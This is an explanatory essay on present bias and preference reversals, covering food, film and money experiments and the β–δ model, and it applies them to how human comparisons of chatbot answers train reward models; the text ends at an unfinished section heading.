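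On the later day, the students chose again without a reminder of what they had picked the week before. A computer then selected one of their advance or immediate choices at random, and they received that lunch for free, so they had a reason to take every choice seriously. The researchers checked 210 of the trays afterwards and found that students had eaten from all of them.

Choices of main dish changed in the same direction as the Amsterdam snack choices. Fruit and vegetables made up 39% of the main dishes that students chose a week ahead and 34% of those they chose on the day. But in desserts, the share rose from 26% to 37%. These shifts offset each other, and Danzer and Zeidler found no significant change in how healthy the whole meals were. Results for calories, saturated fat and an overall nutrition score were similar.

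They suggest that students had a standard in mind for lunch as a whole, so someone who gave in to a burger might have fruit instead of chocolate mousse. This is plausible, but the figures are averages for each type of dish and do not show directly that the same students took less healthy main dishes and healthier desserts.

The study is also smaller than it looks from its 3,666 recorded choices, which count every dish on the menu, whether or not a student took it. The main result comes from 73 people who chose lunch for a single day, first a week ahead and then on the spot.

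With so few people, a moderate shift could go unnoticed. Danzer and Zeidler estimated how much weight students gave to fruit and vegetables when choosing dishes. On the day, this weight was 0.89 lower than in advance for main dishes and 0.59 higher for desserts. For whole meals it was 0.03 lower, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.28 lower to 0.21 higher. Whole meals therefore probably did not shift as much as main dishes did, but a shift a quarter of that size remains possible.

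Students may also have differed in ways the average doesn't show. In the second week, Danzer and Zeidler offered them *commitment*, which meant fixing the following week's lunch with no chance to choose again on the day. The 52% who accepted had already been offsetting less healthy main dishes with healthier desserts. Those who declined had also moved to less healthy main dishes, but their desserts had not improved significantly. When they chose again a week later, they moved towards less healthy desserts instead. This group had only 35 students, so these details may not hold up in a larger study.

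The students also divided sums of money between earlier and later payments, and on average did not favour immediate payment. Those who were more impatient about money weren't noticeably more likely to switch to less healthy food. Estimates for individual students are imprecise, but the result is a reason not to assume that someone who abandons her plans in one area will do so in others.

### Why the snack effect is larger

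These studies differ partly because people could have both options in only some of them. Someone in Amsterdam who took the Snickers had to give up the apple. A Quickflix customer who watches *Alien vs. Predator* on Saturday can still watch *Kokoda Frontline* on Sunday. Her choice appears in the data as a delay, or as two discs returned out of order, even if it was just as impulsive as taking the Snickers.

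| Setting | Shortest wait | Could people have both options? | In advance or earlier | On the spot or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snacks, Amsterdam | None | No | 50.5% unhealthy | 83% unhealthy |
| Snacks, Dutch office workers | None | No | 51.3% unhealthy | 60.5% unhealthy |
| Lunches after class | None | In part | 890 calories | 999 calories |
| Office lunches | 30 minutes | In part | 568 calories | 598 calories |
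| Canteen lunches | Same day | In part | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Groceries | One day | Yes | Slightly more fresh food at five days than at two | Slightly less |

The film rentals don't fit neatly into this table, because customers usually watched both films eventually. Another reason for their small effect is that most of the films weren't very different from each other. The snack experiment compared fruit with chocolate, crisps and nuts, while films rented one after the other typically differed by only about one standard deviation on the should-minus-want scale.

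Extending the straight-line estimate to *Kokoda Frontline* and *Alien vs. Predator* gives a reversal rate of about 18% when the customer rents the documentary first and about 6% when she rents it second. The estimate is rough because few customers rented such an extreme pair, but the gap widens from 2 points to about 12.

Imprecise measurement also makes the rental effect look smaller, because it blurs the difference between should and want films rather than creating a false one. The formula gives two documentaries of the same age and rating nearly the same score, even if a viewer finds one gripping and the other a chore. People may also leave a disc by the front door for days after watching it before they post it.

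Quickflix customers also had more control and more practice than the Amsterdam participants. They chose their own queues, so people who never felt like watching documentaries could stop renting them, and they made the same kind of choice many times.

The gap between what people plan to watch and what they actually watch could be wider on a modern streaming service than it was at Quickflix. An unwatched documentary at Quickflix took up one of three places at home and competed with only two other discs on the night. On a streaming service it takes up no place and competes with the whole catalogue, so a viewer can leave it on her watchlist for years. But she also gives up nothing by adding it, so having it on the list is weaker evidence that she ever meant to watch it.

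When people make a single choice between two options that really conflict, and can have only one and will get it immediately, a shift of 10 to 30 points seems reasonable to expect. The range is wide because it rests mainly on two Dutch snack studies. Large changes of mind also happen with groceries. In a delivery experiment in Chicago and Los Angeles, 46% of 389 people changed their order. Across all the choices people make in an area such as food or films, a shift of a few percent is more likely, and there may be no shift where people can make up for one indulgence elsewhere.

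A large effect in a few choices can produce a small average effect. If one choice in twenty involves a real conflict, and the want option gains 30 points in those cases, the average shift across all choices is 1.5 points.

The same could be true of comparisons between chatbot answers. An annotator has to prefer one answer, as the Amsterdam participants had to pick one snack. But most pairs of answers, like most pairs of films in a rental queue, probably involve little conflict between should and want. A developer who measured the effect of distance across a whole dataset might therefore find almost none, even if distance changed which answer scored higher on homework questions.

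## How present bias produces the reversal

A person who gives extra weight to whatever happens now can order fruit for next week and then take chocolate on the day, without changing her mind about what either snack is worth. The standard economic model of present bias expresses that extra weight as a single number, β, and predicts which pairs of options will produce a reversal.

### The β–δ formula

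Divide time into periods, and let x₀ be the utility a person gets in the current period, x₁ the utility she gets in the next one, and so on. Read and van Leeuwen use a formula that values the whole stream, as she sees it now, at:

Value = x₀ + β(δx₁ + δ²x₂ + δ³x₃ + …)

Here δ (delta) is an ordinary discount factor, usually just below 1, which applies again for each further period of delay. β (beta) applies only once, to everything after the current period. If β is 0.5 and δ is 1, one unit of pleasure now counts as much as two units later. If β is 1, there is no present bias.

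In their example, the should option yields 25 units in the period when a person receives it and 200 in the next, while the want option yields 100 in each period. They set β at 0.5 and δ at 1, so present bias is the only source of discounting.

| When she chooses | Should option | Want option |
|---|---|---|
| For now | 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 | 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150 |
| One period ahead | 0.5 × (25 + 200) = 112.5 | 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100 |

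A person prefers the should option when choosing in advance but switches to the want option when choosing on the spot. Delay reduces the want option's value by 50 units, because half of its benefit was immediate and now counts at the lower rate. It reduces the should option's value by only 12.5 units, because little of that option's benefit was immediate.

### Which pairs reverse

The outcome depends on G, the extra immediate pleasure from the want option, and L, the extra later benefit from the should option. In the example, G is 100 − 25 = 75 and L is 200 − 100 = 100.

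On the spot, the later benefit counts only at the rate β, so the want option wins if G is greater than βL. In advance, β multiplies everything on both sides and cancels out, so the should option wins if L is greater than G. A reversal needs both conditions:

β < G/L < 1

In the example, G/L is 0.75, so the choice reverses only if β is below 0.75. If β were 0.8, the should option would win even in the moment, by 185 to 180. If there is also ordinary discounting, with factor δ, then δL replaces L.

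The same rule applies to the film subscriber. A documentary is worth 3 units to her on the night and 8 afterwards, while an action film is worth 6 on the night and 2 afterwards. The action film gives her 3 more units on the night (G) but 6 fewer afterwards (L), so she reverses her choice only if her β is below 0.5. If the documentary's later benefit drops to 4, L falls to 2, which is less than G, and she prefers the action film however far ahead she chooses.

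Whether she chooses in advance or in the moment, someone with a β of 0.7 therefore picks the should option when G/L is below 0.7 and the want option when it is above 1. She reverses only when G/L is between 0.7 and 1. Many film rentals and grocery orders probably fall outside that range, which helps explain why they show such small average shifts.

The model also allows reversals only from should to want. That fits the Amsterdam snack experiment, although the model doesn't explain the few people who switched to fruit.

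### Why constant discounting never reverses a choice

Impatience alone doesn't produce a reversal. Suppose β is 1 and δ is 0.7, so that a person discounts heavily but at a constant rate. In the moment, the should option is worth 25 + 0.7 × 200 = 165 to her and the want option 100 + 0.7 × 100 = 170. Moving both options one period into the future multiplies both totals by 0.7, which gives 115.5 and 119. She prefers the want option each time, so she would order chocolate rather than fruit even a week ahead.

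Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that plans are always consistent only if people discount the future at a constant rate. He assumed that the weight people give to a future date depends on how far away it is, so the weight changes as the date approaches. People are sure to keep preferring their original plan only if all the remaining weights change by the same factor, which happens only when each extra period of delay multiplies the weight by the same number.

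Strotz imagines a person who decides in 1956 how to divide her consumption between 1957 and 1958. She will confirm the plan in 1957 if she still gives the two years the same relative weight. With present bias, she gives 1958 a weight of δ relative to 1957 when she plans in 1956, but only βδ once 1957 arrives.

### From generations to moments

Strotz suspected that most people overvalue near satisfactions, but he did not use the β–δ formula. Phelps and Pollak (1968) introduced it in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* to describe generations. Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2015) explain that present bias in this setting follows from parents caring imperfectly about their children. Each generation gives full weight to its own consumption and less to that of every later generation.

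Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) applied the formula to conflicts within one person's life. He called the formula *quasi-hyperbolic* because it approximates the hyperbola, a smoother curve that psychologists had fitted to the choices of animals and later people. O'Donoghue and Rabin coined "present-biased preferences" for the underlying tendency.

The smooth hyperbolic curve and the β–δ formula that approximates it differ in how much delay a reversal takes. A common hyperbolic formula divides the value of a reward by 1 + kt, where t is the delay and k measures how steeply a person discounts. With k at 1, it gives the options in the example the same values in the moment as the β–δ formula does, 125 and 150. But the want option still wins when the choice is made one period ahead, the options tie at two periods, and the should option wins only from three periods onwards.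 Under the β–δ formula, the whole change comes with the first period of delay.

The film experiment's results fall between these predictions. Most of the change came with the first week of delay, but some came with the second, where the strict β–δ formula predicts none. The formula's predictions also depend on how long "now" lasts, and *Four days later in Cincinnati* (Read, Frederick and Airoldi, 2012) points out that the model doesn't specify this. An office lunch ordered half an hour ahead, for example, could count as an immediate choice or an advance one.

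### People who foresee the switch and people who don't

A present-biased person may or may not know that she will change her mind. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, call people who know exactly what they will want later *sophisticates* and people who expect to go on wanting what they want today *naifs*. The two types can have the same β and differ only in what they expect to want later.

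If an advance choice is final, both types pick the should option. The Amsterdam participants had no reason to expect a second choice when they ordered, so their orders can't show which of them were naive.

Naifs and sophisticates behave differently when they can revise the choice. A naif orders fruit, expects to eat it, and sees no reason to give anything up for commitment, while a sophisticate would give something up to make the order binding. In the example, she values the should option at 112.5 in advance and the want option at 100, so she would give up as much as 12.5 units of utility now to guarantee the fruit.

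If she can't make the order binding, it won't change what she eats, so she may as well order the chocolate. Strotz calls this strategy *consistent planning*, choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow. A sophisticated film subscriber might leave documentaries off her list because she expects not to watch them, even though she would gladly commit to watching one.

Foresight doesn't always help, because when a reward is immediate, expecting to give in later is a reason to give in now. Suppose that a bottle of wine would give 10 units of pleasure this year, 16 next year and 26 the year after, and that β is 0.5. A naif compares 10 now with half of 26, which is 13, and decides to wait two years. Next year she compares 16 with 13 and drinks the wine. A sophisticate foresees that she would drink it next year, so she compares 10 now with half of 16, which is 8, and drinks it this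 year. O'Donoghue and Rabin call this kind of chain "unwinding".

Most people are probably partly sophisticated and partly naive. O'Donoghue and Rabin take the use of alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs as evidence of sophistication, and the smoker who keeps predicting that she will have the willpower tomorrow as evidence of naivety. The students in the Bavarian canteen who declined to commit to their next lunch weren't necessarily naive. Strotz thought that people don't commit more often mainly because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, which makes the freedom to choose later valuable.

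### Two selves, or one person who dislikes temptation

The β–δ model treats a person as a series of selves, each in charge for one period. Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin's 1981 model instead has two selves at the same time, a far-sighted *planner* and a *doer* who cares only about the present. The planner can restrain the doer, but this takes willpower. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's 2006 model is similar, with one long-run self who can, with effort, restrain a succession of short-run selves. In a related model, Bisin and Benhabib (2004) assume that people have a saving goal and override their automatic impulses only past a certain cut-off.

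The doer has nothing to gain from next week's snack, so the planner makes the advance choice alone and picks the should option. On the spot, the planner has to weigh the effort of restraint. Suppose a person needs c units of effort to pass up each unit of immediate pleasure. Eating the fruit is then worth 225 − 75c and eating the chocolate is worth 200, so she takes the chocolate if c is above one third. In general, she behaves like someone whose β is 1/(1 + c), so choices between the two snacks can't distinguish the models. A c of one third corresponds to the threshold of 0.75 found above.

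The models differ in who wants commitment. If c is 0.2, resisting the chocolate lowers the fruit's value by 15 units to 210, so she eats the fruit as planned. She would still give up as much as 15 units to have no chocolate in the room. A sophisticate in the β–δ model who knows she will stick to the fruit would give up nothing, because the chocolate does her no harm.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's 2001 model makes the same prediction without treating the person as two selves. Her preferences are stable, and they cover both individual options and the sets of options she will choose from. She can choose fruit alone over chocolate alone for next week and still take chocolate when both are in front of her, because only the second choice involves temptation.

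For a pair of options that meets the conditions for a reversal, the models make these predictions:

| Model | Advance choice that will stand | Who would pay to have the want option removed? |
|---|---|---|
| β–δ, naive | Should option | Nobody |
| β–δ, sophisticated | Should option | People who expect to give in |
| Planner and doer, with costly willpower | Should option | People who expect to give in, and people who expect to resist with effort |
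| Temptation as a cost | Should option | People who expect to give in, and people who expect to resist with effort |

The canteen results weakly support the last two. Commitment appealed more to students who were already choosing healthier desserts to make up for their main dishes, and who therefore seemed to need it less. But the groups were small, and the students who accepted commitment may have been better at foreseeing their own lapses.

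Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, argues that the evidence as a whole favours two systems, one fast and automatic and the other slow and deliberate. He is defending a model he helped create, but it is hard to believe that someone reaching for a Snickers has worked out what each of her future selves will do, as a strict sophisticate must. Researchers who study online platforms have since used two-system models to describe people who scroll longer than they would like.

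### Measuring β

Nobody measured the 25 and 200 units in Read and van Leeuwen's example. Read, Frederick and Airoldi warn that in the snack experiment, too, researchers observed only the switch and assumed the pattern of benefits that would explain it. They imagine someone who keeps booking a Thai restaurant and then eating at a Greek one. Present bias explains this only if Greek food gives more of its pleasure immediately and Thai food gives more pleasure overall. Without evidence of that, the term "present bias" labels the switch but doesn't explain it.

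If researchers have people divide a single good between an earlier and a later date, they don't have to guess how the benefits of two different goods are spread over time. The good is usually money, which is easy to measure and deliver but has serious drawbacks.

Someone with savings and a credit card can spend money on whatever day she likes, regardless of when she is paid, so she should take the later payment whenever waiting earns more than the market interest rate. Her choices between payments would then reflect the interest rate and show no present bias, even if she is strongly present-biased about food. She may also prefer cash today because she doubts that a promised payment will arrive, rather than because she is present-biased.

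Many money studies also don't test whether anyone changes a plan. In an experiment by Keren and Roelofsma (1995), 82% of people preferred a smaller sum now to a larger one four weeks later, but only 37% preferred the smaller sum when both were delayed by another 26 weeks. All these choices were made on one day. Read and colleagues point out that a boy who needs money for his girlfriend's birthday in three weeks could choose the smaller sum in the first case and the larger sum in the second, and never change his mind about either.

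When Read and colleagues followed people over time, they found no overall shift towards the earlier reward. They offered 201 Americans a $20 Amazon gift certificate in three weeks or a $21 one in five weeks. Three weeks later, participants chose again, this time with the smaller certificate available within the hour. Nineteen people switched to the smaller certificate and 20 switched to the larger one. In an earlier experiment with 128 people in Britain, there were 44 switches towards the sooner reward and 42 towards the later one. Read and colleagues count these results as evidence against hyperbolic discounting. The results are weaker evidence against present bias in consumption, since someone who receives a gift certificate hasn't yet enjoyed anything.

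### Estimates for food, money and work

Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2022), in *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, asked 697 students at four high schools in Guiyang, China, to divide rewards between two dates three weeks apart. The rewards were money, a healthy snack and an unhealthy snack, and students picked their favourite snacks from short lists. One question offered choices such as 40 Skittles on the first date and 30 on the second, or 20 and then 50. In most questions, waiting earned a larger total. For each type of reward, students answered once when the first date was a week away and again on the day itself.

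The estimates of β were 0.66 for money, 0.70 for healthy food and 0.72 for unhealthy food. The two food estimates were not significantly different, so the students did not seem to be more biased towards the present when the food was more tempting. If that holds generally, people choose chocolate over fruit in the moment because more of its benefit is immediate, not because they discount the future more steeply for chocolate.

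The same students were patient when both dates were in the future. Even when waiting earned nothing extra, they put slightly more than half of each reward on the later date. Present bias therefore doesn't require general impatience, which is why the model needs both β and δ.

These estimates are uncertain, because a second statistical method applied to the same choices gave a β of 0.85 for money and 0.88 to 0.89 for food. Read and van Leeuwen's imaginary pair would reverse at 0.70 but not at 0.88. The shift in behaviour was also modest, with the median student moving only 2 percentage points of the food and 4 points of the money to the earlier date. Estimates varied widely between students. About 65% had an estimated β below 1. For each type of reward, more than 90 students had the lowest estimate the method allowed, and between 31 and 49 had the highest.

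The result for money conflicts with several earlier studies that found no present bias. Cheung and colleagues suggest that those studies recruited people with unusually strong self-control, because students at research universities who sign up for an experiment and arrive on time are good at following plans. Their own participants were teenagers from poorer families who took part during lessons. But poverty doesn't reliably produce the bias, since a study of low-income Guatemalans estimated a β above 1. Cheung and colleagues also argue that access to saving or borrowing can't explain why the teenagers took more money once the first date had arrived.

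Even when people's choices about money reveal present bias, those choices are only a rough guide to what they will choose with food. Cheung and colleagues used estimates from each student's money choices to predict that student's food choices, and were right 45% of the time. Predictions based on estimates from the food choices themselves were right 57% of the time, and random guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

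Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) estimated a β of 0.89 for unpleasant work. Together with the food results, this suggests that β is roughly 0.7 to 0.9 for things people experience directly, although very few studies support that range.

Values this high don't easily explain the Amsterdam experiment on their own. Of the people who ordered fruit, 71% later switched. With a β of 0.9, G/L would have to lie between 0.9 and 1 for nearly all of the switchers, so most people who ordered fruit would have only barely preferred it. A β of 0.7 widens that range, but still implies that few people firmly preferred fruit. Perhaps present bias is stronger for a chocolate bar within reach than for the Guiyang students' snacks, which arrived an hour after they chose. Otherwise, something besides present bias must have contributed to the switching.

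## Other causes of the same reversal

Present bias may not explain all of the switching in Amsterdam, because advance and immediate choices differ in more than timing. People who choose in advance often choose several things together, have to guess what they will want, and may expect a chance to change their minds. Any of these could shift choices from should options to want options, and experiments can tell most of them apart.

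### Choosing several things at once

Itamar Simonson (1990) had people choose snacks for three different days. Of those who chose all three in advance, 64% picked three different snacks, compared with 9% of those who chose one on each day. Planning more variety than one turns out to want is called *diversification bias*, after the paper in which Read and Loewenstein (1995) tried to explain it.

This bias can look like a conflict between should and want. Someone who likes Snickers best might order a Snickers, an apple and some crisps for the next three weeks, and then want a Snickers every week. She chose the apple only for variety, but a researcher would see her drop a should option for a want option. Someone who likes apples best would make the opposite switch, so diversification produces an overall shift towards want options only where most people like them best.

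Read and Loewenstein repeated Simonson's experiment with 378 students in weekly classes. Students who ordered three snacks at once chose 2.27 different kinds on average, and students who chose week by week chose 1.61. Letting students taste everything before ordering made no difference, so uncertainty about what they liked doesn't seem to explain the variety in the first group. Reminding the weekly choosers of their earlier choices barely raised their average, to 1.66, so forgetting doesn't seem to explain their lower variety either.

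Read and Loewenstein blame two habits of thought. One is that people who plan a series of snacks seem to imagine eating them in quick succession, and so expect to tire of their favourite. Among students who picked two snacks of one kind and one of another, 65% of those who chose all three together put the different one in the middle, compared with 28% of those who chose one each week.

The other habit is treating choices as a set because they are offered together. On Halloween in 1993, 13 children chose two chocolate bars at one house, and all 13 took one of each kind. Another 25 chose one bar at each of two neighbouring houses, less than a minute apart, and only 12 ended up with one of each. Both groups were choosing for later, so timing can't explain the difference.

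Present bias can't easily explain the classroom results either, since the menu ranged from Snickers to tortilla chips and had no fruit. To separate the two causes, researchers can have people choose a single item for a single occasion, which leaves nothing to diversify. The Amsterdam participants chose this way, and most of those who ordered fruit still switched. Diversification may still explain part of the film result.

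### Misjudging what one will want

People misjudge their future tastes in other ways. Read and Loewenstein describe an experiment by Kahneman and Snell (1992) in which participants ate yogurt while listening to the same piece of music every day for a week. They expected to like both much less by the end, but they liked the yogurt more on the seventh day than on the first, and their liking for the music fell less than they had predicted.

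A person who chooses an apple for next Thursday, wrongly expecting to want it, will switch on Thursday without any failure of self-control. Misjudging future hunger causes some of these switches, but in the Amsterdam study, groups who were equally hungry both times also switched. People are less likely to misjudge their taste for snacks they have eaten many times than for films they haven't seen.

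Researchers could test for misjudgement by asking people how much they expect to enjoy each option, both in advance and in the moment. If misjudgement is the cause, the ratings should change along with the choice. A present-biased person, by contrast, can correctly predict that the chocolate will taste better and still order the fruit in advance.

People also mispredict what they will do. Khan and Dhar (2007), in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, offered 66 women a choice of magazines in two successive weeks. Of those who had to predict their second choice, 67% named a highbrow magazine such as *The Economist*. In a separate group who actually chose in the second week, 36% took one. The gap could mean that the women misjudged their tastes, or that they were present-biased without knowing it.

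In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) found a different kind of error, in which people misjudged the reasons for their preferences. They showed 50 people pairs of imaginary emails and asked which one they would rather have AI help with. Across 750 comparisons, people tended to choose the email that would take more effort to write, and urgency had no measurable influence. But participants ranked urgency first among the reasons for their choices.

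A rule that weighted the features of an email by people's stated reasons predicted 57.7% of their choices, only slightly fewer than the 61.3% predicted by a rule that used weights from their behaviour. Lai and colleagues call the result a complete inversion of preferences, which is too strong, because urgency had an average rank of 2.06 and effort was close behind at 2.18. The participants also had no real emails to write, so even the comparisons that count as behaviour in this study were not made in the moment. Someone with a reply due in ten minutes might care more about urgency.

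### Thinking abstractly about distant events

According to *construal level theory*, which Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed, people think about distant events more abstractly than near ones. They think of a wedding next year as a celebration of a couple's love, but when the wedding is tomorrow, they think about what to wear and how to get there. Similarly, they might associate an apple next week with eating well, but see an apple now as just less tasty than a Snickers. If abstract thinking brings people's principles to mind, it would lead them to choose should options in advance.

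The theory depends on people thinking more abstractly about distant events. In Liberman and Trope's 1998 study, 32 people imagined doing everyday things either tomorrow or next year, and picked one of two descriptions for each. For locking a door, they chose between "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". Those who imagined next year chose the abstract description more often, by 0.92 standard deviations, a large effect.

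Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, repeated this study in 78 laboratories with 2,941 people. On average, people chose 9.4 abstract descriptions out of 19 for next year and 9.1 for tomorrow, a difference of 0.08 standard deviations. Distance in space and low likelihood, which should also make people think more abstractly, had effects close to zero.

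Supporters of the theory dispute this result. In a commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, they attribute it to inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing instructions, and report a new replication that does find an effect of time. Inattention doesn't seem to be the main problem, because Calderon and colleagues got the same estimate after excluding the 21.5% of people who failed a comprehension question. A better argument for the theory is that many of the abstract descriptions were also more pleasant, which may have hidden some of the effect. Where the two descriptions were equally pleasant, imagining next year raised the odds of choosing the abstract one by about a quarter, which is still far smaller than the original effect.

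Other replications have also failed. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a talk at a psychology conference, reported new attempts to replicate 20 randomly selected studies, 19 of which failed. The four experiments in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* found that distance in time had no systematic effect on people's moral judgements.

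If a year's delay barely changes how abstractly people think, a week's delay probably doesn't change it enough to explain the switching in Amsterdam. Researchers could still test the idea by having people choose for next week and for next year. If more abstract thinking causes the switching, people would choose "should" options more often for next year, whereas the β–δ model predicts no difference because both options are in the future either way.

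### Expecting to do better next time

Someone who expects to face the same choice again next week can take the cookie today and promise herself the yogurt next time. Khan and Dhar argue that this promise reduces the guilt of indulging, so people indulge more when they know another choice is coming.

They tested this by changing only what people expected. When 80 students chose a film for the weekend, 57.5% of those who thought it was a single choice picked a lowbrow film, compared with 80% of those who expected to choose again a week later. In another experiment, 160 women chose between a large cookie and plain fat-free yogurt:

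| What participants expected next week | Took the cookie now |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.5% |
| The same choice again | 70% |
| Yogurt, already decided | 90% |
| A cookie, already decided | 42.5% |

All of these choices were for immediate consumption, so present bias alone can't explain why they differed. A taste for variety could explain why people took the cookie when they expected yogurt later. But it should also have made people who expected another cookie less likely to take the first one, and they took it about as often as people who expected nothing. With 40 people in each group, though, a moderate drop could have gone undetected.

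Guilt ratings in a similar experiment support Khan and Dhar's explanation. On a seven-point scale, women rated the guilt they expected to feel after choosing the cookie at 4.6 if they were choosing only once, and 3.2 if they would choose again. In a further experiment, some participants were told that today's choice was the best guide to next week's. This made it harder to believe they would choose virtuously next time, and the share taking the cookie fell from 90% to 53%. The groups in these experiments were small, and several of the differences barely reach statistical significance.

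Licensing can produce a reversal because people nearly always have a later occasion to choose what they think they should. They may plan to eat a healthy snack next week, but when next week arrives, they can choose an unhealthy one and plan to eat a healthy one the week after. Licensing may also have widened the gap in the film experiment. Participants who chose one film at a time could put off the serious one, while those who chose all three together had to decide then whether to include it. To find out how much licensing contributes, researchers could fix the following week's snack in advance and see whether the reversal shrinks.

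### Time to think

An advance choice may be wiser because people have thought about it for longer. In most experiments, thinking time and the delay before people get anything change together. Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2022) separated the two in *Waiting to Choose* and found that waiting before choosing made people more patient than planning ahead did.

They recruited 122 people online to count the zeros in tables of digits, a dull job that takes about a minute per table. Participants divided the tables between two one-hour work periods. Anyone who did all the work in the first period had 40 tables to count, and putting work off usually added to the total, up to a maximum of 60. Working early was therefore the should option. There were four groups:

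| Group | Saw the options | Chose | First work period began | Average tables in first period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | At the start | At the start | Straight away | 30.4 |
| Waiting period | At the start | An hour later | Straight after choosing | 35.4 |
| Advance choice | At the start | At the start | An hour after choosing | 31.6 |
| Delay only | After an hour | After an hour | Straight after choosing | 29.1 |

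If present bias were the only influence, the advance-choice group would have planned more early work than the immediate group, and the waiting-period group would have behaved like the immediate group. Instead, an hour to consider the options added five tables, while choosing an hour ahead added only 1.25, which could easily be chance. The delay-only group also waited an hour, but without knowing the options, and showed no improvement. So thinking about this particular choice seems to have helped.

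Imas and colleagues suggest that people choose by imagining how each outcome will feel, and that they imagine later outcomes less clearly. They think deliberation helps people imagine those outcomes more clearly, which makes the later drawbacks count for more. In a laboratory version with 72 people, where the researchers could see that nobody asked for advice, the waiting period again increased early work, by 14%. It did not improve scores on trick questions that participants hadn't seen beforehand, so waiting had not made them more careful in general.

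The researchers also gave 258 customers of a grocery in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a coupon for flour. It was worth one bag on the first day and one more each day after that, up to five. When the schedule started on the day they received the coupon, 25% of customers redeemed it for a single bag, compared with 9% when it started a day later. This is weaker evidence, because customers who could use the coupon immediately were already in the shop, and some may have doubted that the shop would honour it later.

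Deliberation still doesn't explain the snack experiment well. The Amsterdam participants got no extra time to think about their orders, and by the second choice they had known the menu for a week. They didn't know they would choose again, so they may not have thought about the menu since, but they were no less prepared than when they ordered. The waiting-period experiments are better evidence that immediate choices can change without any change in when people receive what they choose.

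### Choices that may not count

Adding a documentary to a watchlist has no downside if one can ignore it later, and it may even be pleasant, since it lets a person feel like someone who watches documentaries. Suppose this feeling is worth 1 unit to her, and having to watch the documentary instead of the action film would leave her 5 units worse off. If there is a chance p that her choice will stand, she picks the documentary whenever 5p is less than 1, or p is below one in five. She preferred watching the action film all along, and her later choice of it looks like a reversal only because her earlier choice was unlikely to determine what she watched.

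Researchers could check for this by varying p, the chance that an advance choice counts. Present bias predicts that people will make the same advance choice whether p is one in two or one in a hundred, but people who choose for the good feeling are likely to pick should options more often as p falls.

This explanation fits watchlists and stated intentions better than the main snack experiment, where participants expected to receive what they ordered. The office workers in the later Dutch study only stated an intention, and their reversal was smaller than the one in Amsterdam. If non-binding promises were the main cause, it should have been larger, although the two studies differed in other ways. The canteen students in Bavaria knew that any of their choices might decide their lunch, but they still chose less healthy main dishes on the day.

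Making a nonbinding prediction can also change what people later choose. Some of Read and Loewenstein's students predicted which snacks they would choose in the next two weeks. Over all three weeks, they predicted an average of 1.90 different kinds and later chose 1.94, while students who made no prediction chose 1.61. The students who predicted seem to have treated their predictions as plans. Khan and Dhar avoided this effect by having one group predict and another choose.

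### New information and random error

People also change their minds because they have learned something, or for no particular reason. Both should cause switching in each direction, as in the gift certificate experiments, where about as many people switched to the later reward as to the earlier one. In Amsterdam, by contrast, the switching was one-sided.

When most people choose the should option in advance, random switching can look like a drift towards the want option, because more people are able to switch that way. Suppose that 80 people out of 100 queue the documentary and 20 queue the other film, and that on the night a quarter of each group pick at random between the two. About 10 people will drop the documentary and 2 or 3 will take it up, although the rate of switching is one in eight in both groups. Researchers should therefore compare the rates of switching, not the numbers of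 switchers. In Amsterdam the two rates were far apart.

Random error also can't push choices past the share that pure chance would give. With two films, chance would give each 50%, so error could reduce the documentary's share from 80% to 60%, but not to 40%. In Amsterdam, the share of unhealthy choices rose well above what picking at random would give.

Random changes of mind don't seem to explain diversification bias either. Read and Loewenstein asked students who had ordered three snacks at once whether they would now prefer something else. Of the 37 who changed their minds, 31 wanted less variety. With six snacks on offer, random changes would mostly have added variety, because a snack picked at random would usually be one the student hadn't already chosen.

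New information is harder to rule out as a cause of the reversal when it reaches everybody at once. If the delivery day is cold and wet, for example, a whole office may lose its appetite for fruit. Researchers can reduce this risk by spreading deliveries over many days.

### What each cause would mean for collecting comparisons

If present bias is the main cause, what matters is whether the person comparing two answers is about to use one of them.

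If deliberation causes the reversal, a slow judgement made on the spot resembles an advance choice. A student with homework due might choose the explanation if she had to read both answers and wait a few minutes, and a hurried annotator might choose the bare solution. Developers would then need to record how long people took to choose, as well as whether they were users or annotators.

Diversification would make people choose differently in a batch of comparisons than in a single one. An annotator who judges 50 homework answers in a morning may sometimes pick explanations and sometimes solutions, because always picking the same kind feels wrong. The student sees only one pair, so she picks her favourite. Nobody in these studies tested annotators for this, but a developer could by giving people the same pair alone and in the middle of a batch.

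Licensing would affect users more than annotators. A student who expects to use the chatbot all term can take the solution tonight and feel less guilty by planning to learn the method next week, whereas an annotator has no guilt to relieve. Users would then respond differently when asked about a single answer than when asked what they would like the chatbot to do every time.

If people choose should options because the choice has no consequences for them, developers could add consequences by giving users only the answer they pick. An annotator's preference almost never has consequences for her, so this cause would affect nearly all of her comparisons.

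Misjudgement needs a different remedy, such as asking people to judge an answer after they have used it. Misjudgement also makes questionnaires about what users value a poor substitute for observing their choices. Construal level theory predicts that annotators will favour should options simply because they are judging answers for strangers, but its findings have not replicated well enough to give developers much reason to plan around that. Random error is the easiest cause to deal with, because collecting more comparisons of the same pair averages it out.

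## What a reward model learns from comparisons made at a distance

A student chooses the full solution over the explanation on Sunday night, and on Monday morning an annotator marks the explanation as the better answer. Both may think that the explanation is worth more in the long run and that the solution is more appealing right now, and differ only in how much weight they give each consideration. A reward model learns only from the choices, so its scores depend on those weights.

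### One number for the mix

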